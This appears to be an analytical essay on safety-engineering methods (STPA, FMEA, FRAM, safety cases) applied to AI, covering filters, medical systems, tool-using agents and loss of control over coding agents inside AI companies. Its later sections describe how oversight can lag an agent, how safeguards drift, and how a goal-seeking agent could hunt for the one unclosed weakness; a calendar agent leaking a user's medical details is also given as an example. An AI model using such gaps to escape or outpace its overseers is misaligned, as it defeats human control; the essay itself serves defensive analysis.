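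Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic heard similar complaints earlier that year in eight half-hour interviews for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022). They approached 37 people through personal connections and suspected that the subject deterred some people because discussing known risks may create legal liability. Two participants asked to see the questions first to get approval to answer. Formal hazard analysis was mostly confined to regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, some organisations avoided looking for hazards so that nobody could later blame them for knowing about them.

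Only one of the eight described a formal process that the company tracked. Teams recorded hazards in spreadsheets, and one team left its designer out of the discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Another company paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about occurred, so they got no bonus if someone acted on the warning and prevented the failure.

Martelaro and colleagues put much of the blame on the methods, which they think are too slow and cumbersome for modern software development. They want lighter tools, including card games that prompt teams to discuss what could go wrong. A card game might well help a team that has never discussed hazards, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to postpone a launch or reassure a company that is reluctant to learn about hazards. The larger study's emphasis on incentives and authority is therefore more convincing. Both studies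 recruited people who already cared about these risks, so they probably understate the resistance elsewhere.

### Two methods on one product

For the text-to-image study, Rismani and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists from six countries and interviewed eight people who had built, evaluated or released such models. Rismani then led an FMEA and an STPA for each of three stages of the product's life.

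| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with safety filters in a product | 14 | 16 |
| A film-maker's use of the product | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries. The equal counts mean little, because the analysts did not try to be exhaustive and could have split or merged entries. With both methods, they noticed that a filter meant to remove foreign-language text might also remove new English words. Many such words start in marginalised groups, so the product might be unable to draw what artists from those groups describe. The analysts had not seen anyone discuss this problem before.

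Only the STPA found failures between teams. For example, the company's "responsible ML team", which reviews ethical and legal questions about machine learning, might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. The FMEA missed this because its list of steps covered only the filters, whereas the STPA diagram included both teams as controllers. Part of the difference comes from what the analysts chose to list, since an FMEA of the teams' working process could have included "send the requirements" as a step. The same person led both analyses, so the comparison was not independent. No one checked later whether the predicted problems occurred.

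### One filter through all four steps

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) returned to this product and worked out how the unsafe control actions might occur. One of these actions involves the filter that blocks users' prompts when their similarity to requests for harmful content exceeds a threshold that someone has to set.

In step one, the analysts turned the values that artists and developers had mentioned into six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. They then identified three hazards: the product may create an image that does not match the prompt (H-1), fail to create an image (H-2), or create an unsafe image (H-3).

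In step two, they drew the control structure, with the responsible ML team and the product team at the top. Below them are the prompt filter, the image model and a second filter that screens finished images. The responsible ML team sets the prompt filter's threshold, which is a control action.

Step three produced two unsafe versions of this action. The team may fail to set a threshold for the new product, so the filter keeps an old one, or the team may set an unsuitable one. Either could lead to H-2 or H-3, because a strict threshold blocks harmless prompts and a loose one lets harmful prompts through.

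In step four, the analysts asked why a team would leave an old threshold in place. The team might lack time, it might be unclear who is responsible for the setting, or the team might not know how to change a component that others built. The product team also receives no results from the image filter, so it may not learn that unsafe images are getting past the prompt filter.

A test of the filter might show that the threshold is wrong, but it wouldn't show that nobody is responsible for setting it. Two constraints follow fairly directly: a named person must set and test the threshold for each product before launch, and the product team must receive the image filter's results. The guideline that accompanies *From Silos to Systems* ends just before this step, leaving the writing of safety requirements out of scope. This is a serious gap, because engineers do hazard analysis to get such requirements.

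### Whose losses count

Nobody disputes that falling out of a moving train is a loss. Engineers have mostly used STPA on trains, aircraft and power stations, where people agree about what is unsafe. Rismani and colleagues point out that people disagree about the harms of AI, and their main adaptation addresses this. The guideline, called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), tells analysts to consider three kinds of loss:

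- safety-critical losses, such as death or injury;
- performance-related losses, such as wasted time or a damaged reputation;
- sociotechnical losses, such as loss of privacy or justice.

Analysts should identify the stakeholders and what they value, consult published lists of algorithmic harms and any relevant regulations, and define no more than ten losses.

The guideline draws on two medical projects as well as the text-to-image product. Researchers at a hospital in the Netherlands were developing a program to warn doctors when a premature baby may be about to develop sepsis. The program was running in the background, without influencing care. A Canadian team was developing an algorithm that learns how much insulin an artificial pancreas should give each patient. The analysts met developers of both systems and tried out the guideline on students in a graduate course.

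The sepsis program shows why PHASE treats an AI component's place in the control structure as changeable. The same software provides feedback to doctors if they are free to ignore its warning, but in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it.

In the insulin project, the risks the analysts found depended on where they drew the system boundary. When they analyzed the working device, they found 17 unsafe control actions, which involved giving too much or too little insulin. None directly involved a social or ethical risk. Yet one motive for the project was that clinical trials often leave out minority patients and people with several illnesses, so standard doses may suit them badly. When the analysts moved the boundary to the design of the algorithm, they found that the simulated patients used to train it could also leave out under-represented groups.

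Even with a wider definition of loss, an analysis can leave out some people's losses. In the text-to-image study, the analysts linked unsafe images to losses of diversity, accessibility, quality and reputation. Their FMEA mentions that sexual images made without the subject's consent can damage that person's mental health, but none of the six STPA losses covers that damage. The list came from artists and developers, who wanted to protect their own reputations and their companies'.

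Adding losses also brings conflicts between constraints. Suppose the prompt filter gives each prompt a score $x$ and blocks it when $x \ge t$. The two kinds of error are

$$F(t) = P(x \ge t \mid \text{harmless}), \qquad G(t) = P(x < t \mid \text{harmful}).$$

Raising the threshold $t$ blocks fewer harmless prompts but lets more harmful ones through. Unless the filter separates the two kinds perfectly, no threshold can satisfy both "never block a harmless prompt" and "never pass a harmful one". A better filter, or a person who reviews doubtful prompts, would reduce this conflict but not eliminate it. Someone has to decide how many film-makers it is acceptable to block in order to stop one harmful image.

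STPA has no procedure for deciding which harm is worse. FMEA does produce an answer, but only because analysts make that decision, less visibly, when they assign severity scores. The analysts gave a severity of 6 to letting inappropriate language through and 7 to rejecting acceptable prompts. A film-maker might agree with that order, but many parents would reverse it.

### Asking people outside the company

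One response is to let more people take part in the analysis. Researchers at Delft tried this with a Dutch city's algorithm register, a public list describing the algorithms a government uses (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*). The city listed 18 in use, and the researchers chose Avola, a program that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies written law as fixed rules and does not learn from data.

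The eight participants came from the city's staff, civil society organisations and the offices of municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between citizens and the city. They used the register to map the program and the people and rules that govern it. The researchers based an STPA on these maps and, with the participants' help, identified three hazards that the register alone would not have revealed: the city might deny people benefits, the system's performance might deteriorate, and people might be unable to contest a wrong decision.

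An ombudsman hears from people who have failed to settle a dispute with the city, so would plausibly notice a weak appeals process. But the register is easy to improve on. An experienced analyst who had interviewed a few caseworkers, or who remembered the childcare benefits scandal, might have found the same hazards.

De Troya and colleagues also recruited intermediaries rather than benefit claimants as such, partly because people who suffer harm often need legal or technical help to make their case. That is reasonable, but an intermediary may rank losses differently from a claimant. Participation can make the list of losses longer and fairer, but people may still disagree about how to weigh them. In this city the ombudsmen report to the elected council, so their concerns can at least reach people with the authority to decide.

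### Deadlines, labour and language models

The most common practical objection is that hazard analysis takes too long for companies that constantly change their products. One of Martelaro's interviewees said that as soon as a team finishes reviewing a system, it has to start again. Another introduced a new method at a company that liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule.

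Each analysis in the text-to-image study took 10 to 12 hours, so all six took 60 to 72 hours, or less than two working weeks for one person. This excludes the interviews and workshops, and a complete analysis would take longer. The work could be a burden for a start-up whose few data scientists do everything. A large AI company can easily spare the time, but finishing the analysis early enough is harder. A team that finishes a week before launch provides the requirements too late, which the study lists as an unsafe control action.

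Some engineers now reply that language models can do much of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing literature in which a model drafts the losses, hazards and unsafe control actions, and an engineer judges them. In the paper's own tool, the model first proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. The software then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply.

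$n$ control actions produce $4n$ entries, and the model cannot skip any. But if the model leaves a controller out of the control structure, the software creates no entries for that controller. Leveson and Thomas's claim of completeness has the same limit.

Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself. A language model can cite a safety standard that does not exist, or write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". The controllers in their analysis include the language model, the automatic checks on its output and the engineer. The dangers they found included an unrecorded call to the model, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis.

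They used these dangers to derive eight rules for running the tool, in addition to 21 rules for how the model should write. They tied each rule to the code that enforces it. For example, the tool does not email a report that has failed its checks unless an engineer gives a written reason for sending it. PHASE leaves out this step of turning hazards into enforceable constraints.

Tetteh and colleagues also tested the tool by having pairs of models analyse its design. The output of a strong pair, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, covered 18 of the 21 writing rules and all eight operating rules. A weaker pair covered 12 writing rules and three operating rules. Even stronger models will probably do better. In separate adversarial tests, the writing rules raised the tool's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

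A program counted a rule as "covered" when certain words appeared in the analysis, so an analysis could cover a rule and still be wrong. The coverage score did not rise steadily as the researchers added rules, and the version with no rules identified the most hazards specific to AI tools. The researchers also report that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the experiment under fixed settings.

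An engineer also has to check what the tool drafts. Across models from five companies, it listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Spending five minutes on each of 183 entries would take about 15 hours, longer than Rismani took to analyse a whole stage by hand. Like Uber's test driver, the engineer would also be watching for occasional mistakes by a machine that is usually right.

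A language model helps least with the obstacles that Rismani's interviewees described. It can draft a plausible control structure, but someone inside the company has to say who actually sets the filter's threshold, and a manager has to be willing to delay the launch if no one sets it.

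## Hazard analysis for AI agents and loss of control

An AI agent that writes code can run commands, change files and start further jobs while the people responsible for it are doing other work. Researchers concerned with existential risk have long worried about *loss of control*, in which people become unable to direct, correct or stop such systems. Since 2025, several groups have tried to put this worry in a form that engineers can analyse.

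"Loss of control" covers several fears. Some writers imagine a very capable system with the wrong goals suddenly breaking out, while others imagine people gradually losing control as they hand over more and more decisions. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the term covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio's 2025 report uses it only for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

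### Every accident as a loss of control

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) try to bring fears about losing control of AI into one framework in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. In Leveson's theory, every accident is a loss of control, because a control structure failed to keep the system within its safety constraints. The AI may have resisted a command, but its overseers may also have lacked information, or a manager may have refused to switch off a profitable product.

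This gives engineers something to examine, but it also changes what the phrase means. Let $x(t)$ be the state of the system at time $t$, and let $S$ be the set of states that meet every safety constraint. In Leveson's sense, people have lost control if $x(t) \notin S$ at any time. The permanent loss that worries existential-risk researchers requires much more:

$$\exists t_0\ \forall u \in U\ \forall t > t_0:\ x_u(t) \notin S,$$

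where $U$ contains every course of action still open to people at time $t_0$, and $x_u(t)$ is the state that follows if they take action $u$. In words, nothing anyone can still do will bring the system back. A train door that closes on a passenger is a loss of control in Leveson's sense only, since a guard can open it again.

The broader meaning is useful for prevention because a permanent loss of control also breaks a constraint, and smaller lapses may give some warning. But no one can tell from a count of lapses whether one of them could become permanent.

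Barrett and colleagues analyse a simple loop in which people oversee a process that contains an AI, send it commands and receive information back. For each part of the loop, they list ways the AI could undermine control. A company may depend on the AI too heavily to take it offline, or may relax a rule after a year in which it avoided incidents only by luck. Overseers may also be wrong about the model's goals or abilities.

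Barrett and colleagues tried the list on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' messages and flags bomb plots. In one scenario they identified using the list, overseers add a keyword to the agent's instructions and unexpectedly make it worse at judging other conversations. They found the list easy to apply, though they were testing it on their own example.

Barrett and colleagues state that the framework does not attempt to address alignment. It includes misalignment as a cause, so an analyst will remember to ask whether a model's goals differ from the intended ones, but it offers no way to find out or to change those goals. The detailed analysis also leaves out groups of interacting agents, AI systems that improve themselves, and malicious insiders. Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether the framework could apply to superintelligence, and say "there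 can be no current evidential support" for it.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a research agent inside an AI company and found technical and organisational causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. Mylius also noted that AI companies' safety frameworks, which describe what abilities would make a model dangerous and how the company would respond, mentioned workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method for finding hazards.

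In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to a fuller version of this case. They assembled a composite company from laws and from documents by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. The company's agent writes code and may affect the systems that train and test later models. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

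The imaginary company already restricts access to its models, monitors its agents, has people review code before using it, and confines at least some agents to restricted environments. Carlucci and colleagues wanted to know what could still go wrong despite these precautions. They decided against estimating probabilities because there is no agreed way to break loss of control into steps and no past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

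| Method | What the analyst studies | What the analyst looks for |
|---|---|---|
| STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) | Published safety frameworks, company reports and laws | Missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback |
| STPA | A diagram of controllers, commands and feedback | Unsafe control actions and their causes |
| FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) | Everyday activities and how they affect one another | Normal variations that combine into danger |

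### Gaps in the published frameworks

Cody Fleming developed STECA at MIT for systems that exist only as a written concept. The analyst needs a description of who controls what. AI companies don't publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote it from public sources. They then built a model with 21 rows, each listing a controller, a control action, the process it acts on and the feedback the controller receives. Where the sources didn't supply an entry, they wrote "absent".

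This produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents are fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls but much vaguer about who is responsible for them. Four control actions have no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use;
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, and producing the quarterly summaries that California's SB 53 requires;
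- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model if confidence in it falls;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

Carlucci and colleagues accept that someone inside a real company may do all of these things. But outsiders can't check, even though California law requires the risk assessments and incident reports.

They also found that the documents describe controls without identifying who writes the rules for them. For example, a company may have software that permits only approved commands, but no named person who keeps the list up to date. Reviewers look at changes to the code one at a time, so they could approve a hundred small exceptions without noticing that the policy as a whole had become too loose.

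Another of their findings is less convincing. They say that a named officer can expand the use of a model, by allowing temporary deployment before a full audit, but that no named controller can reduce it. But another row of their model gives the same officer the power to restrict deployment. The documents do have a narrower gap, because they don't identify who can withdraw a model that staff are already using.

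The composite probably also flatters individual companies, because it pools safeguards that no single company may have in full.

### A stop command that comes too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues used a simpler diagram with three controllers: a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the coding agent. They identified eight hazards, one of which is that the safeguards do not match the abilities or autonomy of the model in use. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that the safeguards must always be adequate for the model. If they aren't, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

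One of the oversight team's control actions is to stop a running copy of the agent. This becomes unsafe if the command comes after the agent has already produced something harmful. Carlucci and colleagues give two main explanations. The team may see the danger but have to wait for the company's approval process, or the warning may be stuck in a queue. The command arrives in time only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

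According to the public documents, a flagged session waits about 30 minutes for a person to review it. Suppose approval takes another 10 minutes and a harmful change takes effect after 20. The team stops the agent at least 20 minutes too late, even though every person and program has worked as intended. If the company adopts a faster model, $t_{\text{harm}}$ shrinks while everything on the left stays the same, so safeguards that were adequate for the old model can become too slow.

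In this example the mismatch causes the late command, but Carlucci and colleagues list the late command as leading to the mismatch, because STPA traces unsafe control actions to hazards. That link is hard to follow, since stopping an agent late doesn't make the safeguards any weaker. The late command fits better with another hazard on their list, that the agent works faster than its overseers can detect and correct problems, but their table doesn't connect the two. This looks like a clerical error, and it matters because engineers use these links to decide which constraints to write.

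One constraint is that if oversight can't keep up with an agent, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output until the checks are complete. This would make the agent less useful, so a manager has to be willing to accept the delay. Telling the team to stop agents sooner can also cause problems. A sudden stop can leave the code half changed, and repeated false alarms may make staff less willing to act on the next warning.

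A language model drafted about 250 explanations for the unsafe control actions, and a separate copy grouped them into 35 general types. Carlucci and colleagues checked the results but warn that the model may have skewed which explanations they considered. Tetteh and colleagues used STPA to analyse such tools. They add that a tool's instructions may change between runs, or that different versions of a model may produce parts of the same analysis without anyone noticing.

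### Drift in ordinary work

Erik Hollnagel developed FRAM, and Leveson has criticised his Safety-II approach at length. Carlucci and colleagues use methods from both schools because a well-designed control structure can still deteriorate in daily use.

An analyst using FRAM divides the work into activities, called functions, and describes each by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. The output of one function may be an input or a control for another. The analyst then considers what happens if several functions vary at once, each within its normal range.

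Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions. Four are a developer's work with the agent, the agent's own coding, the review of its code and the monitoring of its activity. The other two provide computing infrastructure and set the company's rules. They found four ways in which control could weaken without anything breaking:

- **Safeguards loosen together.** Staff add exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to find anything and leave review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all push in the same direction.
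- **A new model arrives.** Its abilities change overnight, while the monitoring still suits the old one.
- **The agent's work becomes the standard.** As agents write more of the code, tests and documentation, their habits increasingly define what reviewers regard as normal.
- **Reviewers rely on the agent's explanation.** They read its account of a change before or alongside the code, and look for confirmation instead of judging the code independently.

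When safeguards loosen together, the overall risk can grow much faster than the failure rate of any one safeguard. Suppose monitoring, automated tests and human review each miss 10 per cent of dangerous changes, independently of one another. All three then miss one dangerous change in 1,000. If drift doubles each rate to 20 per cent, all three miss eight in 1,000. If they also come to miss the same changes, all three miss 200 in 1,000.

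The three methods complement each other best in explaining the mismatch between model and safeguards. The public documents don't show who keeps the rules up to date. A new model can therefore arrive before anyone has adjusted the monitoring, leaving the oversight team to learn of a problem too late to stop it.

### What public documents can support

Hollnagel designed FRAM for observing how people actually work. Carlucci and colleagues worked only from published accounts of how the work is supposed to go, and they say they have not confirmed that any of the hazards they identified occurs in practice. They also say that other analysts might draw the control structure differently and find different hazards. They rightly regard this as normal for qualitative methods, but a second team working independently would have shown how much the results depend on the analyst.

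They claim that testing models alone would have produced none of their findings. This is plausible, because testing a model doesn't show who is allowed to withdraw it. But finding more than model tests do is a low standard. They don't compare their results with what experienced staff could find by discussing possible failures for the same amount of time, and they took some of the most worrying facts, including the monitoring delay, from the companies' own reports.

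The six losses in the analysis are all the company's: intellectual property, ethical and safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and control over its code and infrastructure. Deaths outside the company are not included. Carlucci and colleagues argue that society is a separate, higher-level stakeholder, and that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too vague. That boundary is reasonable for a company's engineers, but a company could avoid all six losses and still endanger the public, so somebody also has to analyse the larger system that includes regulators and the people at risk.

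Carlucci and colleagues deliberately don't rank the hazards, since that would require the companies' internal data. They recommend that companies regularly report figures such as the share of agent activity they monitor, the time between an alert and an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Companies would publish summaries and give an auditor the full data in confidence. These figures would also help test the FRAM analysis, because they should get worse over time if safeguards drift.

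They found that STPA needed little adaptation, perhaps because they treated the agent as a single box in a diagram. *RL-STPA* (2026), which covers systems that learn by trial and error, starts from the premise that analysts must reinterpret the steps of STPA when a controller has been trained rather than designed by an engineer. Kroll and colleagues consider it an open question whether Leveson's tools need to change for systems that people specify through examples. They also warn that the more detailed such an analysis is, the more easily people may mistake passing it for being safe.

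### Rules for an agent's tools

Software engineers have used STPA to write rules that a computer can enforce. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts, with tools to list events, change events and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, mentioning the reason. Each tool worked correctly, but using them together disclosed the user's private medical information.

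Doshi and colleagues begin with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. The other people at the meeting want to know about changes, so another is a late notice. Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from these losses, then rewrite the requirements precisely enough for a program to check.

For privacy, let $D(m)$ be the set of event details that the agent used to write message $m$, and let $A(r)$ be the details that recipient $r$ may see. The program allows the email only if

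$$D(m) \subseteq A(r).$$

For timely notice, the agent must email every attendee once, immediately after it changes an event. Doshi and colleagues sort such rules into four levels:

| Level | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|
| Block | Private details must not go into an email |
| Require | The agent must notify every attendee after a change |
| Allow | The first notice to each attendee needs no approval |
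| Confirm | The user must approve any use of private information |

A separate program would check each tool call before it runs, so enforcement wouldn't depend on the agent following the rules. To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues modelled the agent in Alloy, a language whose software searches every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. The software quickly found a leak when the model had no rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people.

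The guarantee covers the model of the agent, not a working product, and it depends on correct labels. If the calendar marks the medical appointment as public, the rule will let it through. The process also leaves out much of STPA, including the diagram of controllers and the four kinds of unsafe control action. It mainly keeps Leveson's practice of starting from losses and ending with constraints.

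In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, an overlapping team (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) then reviewed 80 sets of safety and security tests for agents and found that 85 per cent stated no verifiable requirements. The team also examined 126 requirements for three kinds of agent, which handled customer service, a car's voice controls and medical records. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74 per cent), and 88 of those needed only simple checks. For example, an airline's software can refuse to cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken, but in one test this rule appeared only in the agent's written instructions.

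Code could not enforce rules about tone, made-up information or common sense, or some rules about the order of a conversation. Enforcing the other rules did not make the agents less useful. The agents sometimes completed more tasks, probably because a blocked action prompted them to try a safe alternative. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from checking an agent's whole plan before it uses any tool. Agents checked this way broke none of the specified policies and completed, on average, 1.7 times as many tasks as agents using the best existing methods.

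STPA supplied some of the rules for the medical-records agent. An automated tool produced 5,138 candidate requirements, and Hong and colleagues kept a random 4 per cent to make the work manageable. After further merging and sampling, 38 rules remained. Random sampling is acceptable in a study of what code can enforce, but a hospital couldn't discard most of its possible hazards this way.

### Agents that plan against the system

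The most serious objection to using safety engineering for loss of control is that a capable agent with its own goals, unlike a worn brake, might choose the worst moment to fail. Carlucci and colleagues accept this objection for FRAM, which assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. None of their four patterns involves an agent that deliberately works against its overseers.

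STPA is less vulnerable because a constraint can hold regardless of the agent's motives. A stop command that works without the agent's cooperation will stop a hostile agent as well as a confused one. William Young and Leveson had already adapted STPA for security in 2013, as STPA-Sec. In STPA-Sec, analysts first identify the states a system must never enter, then consider attackers and their techniques.

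*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises STPA-Sec for neglecting security problems that are not safety problems, such as breaches of confidentiality, and for giving analysts too little guidance. The criticism about confidentiality depends partly on how losses are defined, since Leveson's definition can include leaked data. The lack of guidance matters more for AI, because the standard steps don't prompt analysts to ask what an adversary wants, knows and can do.

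Gaps in the analysis also matter far more when an adversary is looking for them. Suppose a constraint can fail in 100 equally likely ways, and a company finds and closes 99 of them. It has removed 99 per cent of the accidental risk. An agent that is searching for a weakness still has one left, and the remaining risk depends on whether it can find it. If scenario $i$ occurs by chance with probability $w_i$, and the safeguards then fail with probability $m_i$, the risks are roughly

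$$R_{\text{accident}} = \sum_i w_i m_i, \qquad R_{\text{adversary}} \approx \max_i m_i,$$

where the second formula assumes an agent that is determined to cause harm and knows the safeguards well. Barrett and colleagues accept that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find everything. Companies therefore also need people who attack the safeguards on purpose, and the list of unsafe control actions can help them decide what to test.

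Rules enforced by a separate program work well for narrow agents. The calendar agent has three tools, so engineers can specify what it may do with each. A coding agent that can run almost any command is much harder to restrict this way. Doshi's and Hong's teams both recommend their approach for agents with a limited task, so the strongest guarantees are available for the agents that existential-risk researchers worry about least.

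Barrett and colleagues compare controlling more capable AI systems to controlling human organisations. Engineers have used STPA on organisations where a chief executive directs thousands of people who together are far more capable than any one person. A board of directors also controls an organisation more capable than itself by setting budgets, ordering audits and dismissing managers, and an aviation regulator can oversee pilots without flying better than they do.

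Barrett and colleagues add that an AI may differ from an organisation in speed, in how hard it pursues a goal and in how widely it can deceive. Employees also have separate interests and can report one another, whereas many copies of one model may share goals and blind spots. Even human organisations sometimes defeat their own controls, as Silicon Valley Bank did when it changed the assumptions in its risk model. The comparison with organisations makes it reasonable to look for workable controls on systems somewhat more capable than their overseers, but it provides little evidence about superintelligence.

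Barrett and colleagues think that modelling a superintelligence's control structure could help even if the system turned out to be uncontrollable, because designers could learn from the analysis that they should not build it. But to reach that conclusion, an analyst would need to know what the system could do to its own controls, and nobody can observe that before the system exists.

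## The safety case and Leveson's objection to it

After a hazard analysis, someone still has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. In several British industries, the operator has to justify that decision with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. AI companies have begun to write similar documents. But Leveson, whose methods AI researchers were borrowing over the same period, had criticised safety cases in 2011, so a company that wants to follow safety engineering has to choose between engineers who disagree about them.

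Safety cases spread partly because of disasters. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended that every operator write a safety case for a regulator to examine. Under the older approach, the regulator listed the required equipment and inspectors checked it. A safety case makes the operator, who knows the installation better, responsible for showing that it is safe. This approach suits AI because no regulator yet knows enough to write such a list.

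### Claims, argument and evidence

A *claim* is a statement that may be true or false, such as "this model cannot plan a cyberattack". *Evidence* is whatever supports it, such as test results or records of past incidents. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose a company wants to release a model, and its main claim is that the release will not enable people with little training to shut down a power station through its computers. It might rely on four supporting claims:

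| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Every such attack requires a way from the office network into the control system | Investigations of past attacks |
| 2. The model cannot find a way in, or teach a novice to find one | No success in 40 attempts on a simulated network |
| 3. The attempts show the most that the model can do | Specialists supplied good tools and instructions, and a copy trained to pass the test also failed |
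| 4. Nobody outside the company can make the model much more capable | The model stays on the company's servers |

The argument is that if every attack needs a step the model can't help with, the model can't make the attack possible. It needs all four claims, and the test results bear directly on only one of them. If the company is 95 per cent sure of each claim, it can be sure of all four only to

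$$1 - 4 \times 0.05 = 0.80$$

in the worst case, where the doubts never overlap. The tests are also weaker than they look. Forty failures are compatible with a success rate of about 7 per cent, and a real attacker can try hundreds of times.

### From proposals to published reports

This is an inability argument, one of four kinds that Joshua Clymer and colleagues described in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop the model from causing one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move away from inability arguments as models improved. Later that year, Marie Buhl and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that companies could use safety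 cases for their own decisions and governments could use them in regulation.

The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, made safety cases part of its research programme in 2024. Its staff and collaborators published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, and later sketches of arguments based on control and on alignment. These show what a full argument would need, but none justified the release of a real product. Since February 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework has required a review of a safety case before the general release of any model that reaches one of its dangerous-capability levels.

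Anthropic came closer to publishing a safety case. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They published the report with an internal review and a review by METR. Anthropic later published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and broader risk reports in February and August 2026.

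Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has the form of a safety case. Its section on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered enough ways in which harm could occur. The report then presents evidence and limitations.

The differences are mostly about who decides. An offshore operator has to satisfy a regulator, but Anthropic writes the report, sets the thresholds and judges whether it has met them. Its policy changes between the previous report and the August one included an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. The August report covers models that the company was already using and concludes with a level of risk, whereas a safety case has to show that the risk is acceptable, which requires somebody to specify beforehand how much risk is acceptable.

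### Why Leveson objects

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson uses "assurance case" as the general term and keeps "safety case" for an argument that a system is safe. Her main objection is that arguing for safety leads to confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and read ambiguous evidence in its favour. A hazard analyst who sets out to show that the same system is unsafe will look in different places. In the power station example, the company's author would report the 40 failed attempts, while the hazard analyst would ask how a novice might get in without the step that all 40 attempts tested.

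The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel most probably escaped during the refuelling and reached a duct that carried very hot air. Engineers had added the refuelling equipment in 1982, during the Falklands War, to an aircraft designed in the 1960s.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod not long before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft must be safe anyway because it had been in service for some thirty years. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "riddled with errors" and "essentially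 a 'paperwork' exercise", in a passage that *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes.

The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the inquiry named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave also concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and saved the aircraft, and he recommended keeping the practice, with shorter documents and the new name "risk cases". The Nimrod accident is good evidence that a safety case can give false comfort, but weaker evidence that arguing for safety is the wrong task, because the people who compiled the list of hazards were doing a hazard analysis and didn't finish it.

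Leveson's comparison between industries is weaker still. She wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, a consultant who reviewed her paper, called this a "bold statement". Drilling at sea would be dangerous under any system of regulation, so a fair test would compare offshore operators who have to write safety cases with those who don't. The Deepwater Horizon disaster happened in American waters, where the law did not require safety cases.

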